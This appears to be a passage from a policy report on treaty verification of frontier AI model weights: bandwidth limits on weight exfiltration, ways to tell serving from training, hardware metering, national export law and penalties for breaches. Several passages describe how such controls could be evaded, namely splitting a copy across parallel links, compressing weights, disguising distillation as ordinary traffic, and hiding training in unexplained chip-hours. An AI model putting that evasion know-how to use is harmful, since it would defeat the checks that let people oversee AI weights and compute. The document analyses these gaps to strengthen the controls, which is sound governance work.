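A hidden copy is most likely to be found because someone reveals it. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work, and these methods have a long record in other fields. A treaty should protect and pay people who report an undeclared copy, including staff who helped to make it.

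### Limiting the data that leaves

Anthropic already limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, and a treaty could turn such limits into a rule that inspectors check. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. The time to copy it is

time = size in bits ÷ speed of the connection

This comes to about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second.

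The slower connection can still carry a useful service. At four bytes a token, 10 megabits per second is enough for roughly 312,000 tokens a second, or about 6,000 people each receiving 50 tokens a second. A service that produced images or video would need a far higher limit, which would protect the weights much less.

The limit has to apply to the whole site. If ten groups of chips each held a full copy of the model and each had its own 10-megabit line, a thief could take a different tenth from each group and have the whole model in about 22 hours. A thief could also compress the model to half a byte per parameter, which would lose some quality but let a single line carry it in 4.6 days.

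The limit does not stop an employee from carrying out a disk, and it does nothing about copies that left before the treaty. It also does little against distillation. The 32 billion tokens in the earlier example come to about 128 gigabytes, which the 10-megabit line could send in 28 hours. This traffic would look like ordinary service because it consists of ordinary answers.

### Telling serving from training

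Inspectors also need to know whether a host's chips are answering customers or training a model. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later reduce the number of inspections and let owners use their chips more freely. Koopmanschap and Barten note that, under the draft, owners must switch off any chips whose use nobody can verify, and inspectors keep checking that those chips stay off.

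Limits on connections between chips could also help. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow ones outside. The slow links can carry finished text, but not the large corrections that groups exchange when they train a model together. For a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange over a 10-megabit-per-second link would take about 18 days, and ordinary training needs one at every step. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see the host's code.

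However, newer training methods exchange less data, and a group of chips can still train by itself. At 35% of their maximum speed, 128 H100s would use the whole post-training allowance of 10^23 FLOP in about 26 days. Slow links therefore protect better against a large new training run than against a forbidden update.

Another approach is to infer what computers are doing from their power use and network traffic. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Those results came from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on operators who try to disguise their work.

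Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose ten of 1,000 groups of chips are secretly being used for training, and the classifier is right 95% of the time both for those ten and for the rest. It would flag nine or ten of the groups used for training and about 50 of the others, so about five in six alarms would be false. Inspectors can use the method to decide where to look first, but not to prove a breach.

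Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to distinguish training from customer use. The model spends much of the training run writing attempts at problems, which requires the same work from the chips as answering customers.

Inspectors could instead account for every chip-hour. The host would record what its chips did, and inspectors would check that the unexplained hours were too few for a forbidden run. Only a small share could go unexplained. If a host has 10,000 H100s and can't explain 3% of their time, the missing hours equal 300 chips working full time, which could use up the post-training allowance in 11 days.

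| Method | What it can show | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Declared chips stay in place | Usable now, if governments grant access |
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours each customer used | Companies already keep them; they omit privately owned machines |
| Hash of stored weights | The file has not changed | Usable now |
| Slow outside connections | Weights can't leave quickly | Feasible with small changes to existing equipment |
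| Power and traffic analysis | Which chips may be training | Works with cooperative operators |
| Trusted execution environment | Which weights are running | Commercial chips offer it; doubtful against states |
| Rerunning samples | Records match the registered model | Proposal; needs a site that both sides trust |
| Tamper-proof metering on chips | Total operations performed | Proposal |

Many treaty proposals rely on the method in the last row. H100s already have counters that track their operations, but Nvidia designed these for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one design, which adds a secure processor to existing chips. They think engineers could build and test it in under two years.

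The two assessments differ more in tone than in substance. Scher and Thiergart think governments could verify many agreements even at short notice, because physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. A government that admits inspectors can already show fairly well what its declared hosts are doing, but no method in the table lets it show that it has no other copy of the model.

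Ansari suggests judging the hardware by whether it reveals tampering, the standard nuclear inspectors use, since no device can resist a state indefinitely. The same standard would suit a sealed server or a network limiter. If a seal is broken, the other side knows to stop relying on the register, although this does not undo the copying of a file.

### National law

A treaty binds governments, which then have to bind their companies. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025, might have served as a model. It required a licence to export the closed weights of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. Gomes reports that the department exempted published weights because it thought the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being.

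This exemption was backwards for an API-only tier. A company would have needed permission to send its weights to one foreign host, but not to publish them online, where anyone abroad could download them.

The rule never had any effect. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The text formally remained until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect and replaced it with controls on chips and on remote access to them. Holland & Knight confirms that the change removed the control on weights. Drafters can borrow some of the American rule's wording, but it provides no evidence about whether such a rule works.

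Export law would be too narrow because it does not stop a company from giving weights to a domestic customer. The United States and China also seem to disagree about what counts as an export. The American order of June 2026 required a licence before any foreigner could use two hosted models, while China's commerce ministry says that API access to a restricted model falls outside its controls. A treaty should define the transfer of weights itself rather than rely on each country's definition of an export.

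American law raises a further difficulty. Gomes writes that courts have consistently treated computer code as protected speech, so a government must meet a very strict test to stop its publication in advance. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system. Vagle's approach is safer for a drafter, since a treaty can't override the US Constitution. A drafter who follows it would probably replace a flat ban on publication with a licence that has published criteria, a short deadline and a quick appeal to a court.

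Law can do much less once a model's weights are published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control at publication and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Governments were already trying controls at some possible chokepoints in 2026. The November rule restricts access to large amounts of computing power, which could hinder someone who wants to retrain a published model or serve it to millions of people, but would do little to stop a group that needs only sixteen chips.

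Governments can also punish the publisher. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (July 2026) thought it almost certain that the US government would try to protect American investment in frontier models by putting some Chinese technology companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them. Such sanctions may deter the next release, but they don't affect the copies people already have, and Alibaba's Qwen models alone have been downloaded more than a billion times.

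Clouds and download sites are another possible chokepoint, though an order to remove a model would mostly hinder people who obey the law.

### Responding to a breach

Publishing a model's weights is easy to detect but impossible to reverse, so enforcement has to focus mainly on prevention. Because detection is nearly certain, a penalty will deter a company if it clearly exceeds what the company stands to gain. Treaty members could require each company that hosts a model to deposit a large sum, which it would forfeit if it published the weights, and could make the responsible executives personally liable. After a release, members should warn the organizations most exposed, such as software companies and hospitals, and give them early help with patches.

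An accidental leak needs gentler treatment, at least if the host reports it within hours. A company that faces ruin for admitting a theft will be tempted to keep quiet, which would deprive defenders of time they need to respond.

A secret transfer to a customer or a foreign government can sometimes be undone if inspectors find it before the recipient makes more copies. The first steps are to freeze the recipient's machines, trace who had access and destroy the copies. Deterring secret transfers requires larger penalties. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain, which may exceed what a company can pay. Rewards for whistleblowers are a better use of money, because they raise the chance of discovery.

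Weakened safeguards are the easiest breach to repair and may be the easiest to hide. Suppose a host turns off its screening for one week a year to save money. Twelve tests a year, on random days, would have about a 21% chance of catching this, and 52 tests about 63%. Automated tests are cheap enough to run every day. A host that fails one should have to restore the safeguard at once and pay a fine, and a host that fails repeatedly should lose the right to serve the model. Inspectors should also check the host's records for misuse while the screening was off.

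A government may itself cause the breach, for instance by ordering a company to hand its weights to the army. The MIRI draft relies on the usual international pressure in such cases, including sanctions and visa bans. The treaty should keep the ban on publication in force even after a member has broken it, although treaties often let the other side suspend its own obligations in response. If one country published an over-cap model and its rival published another in retaliation, both models would be permanently available to everyone.
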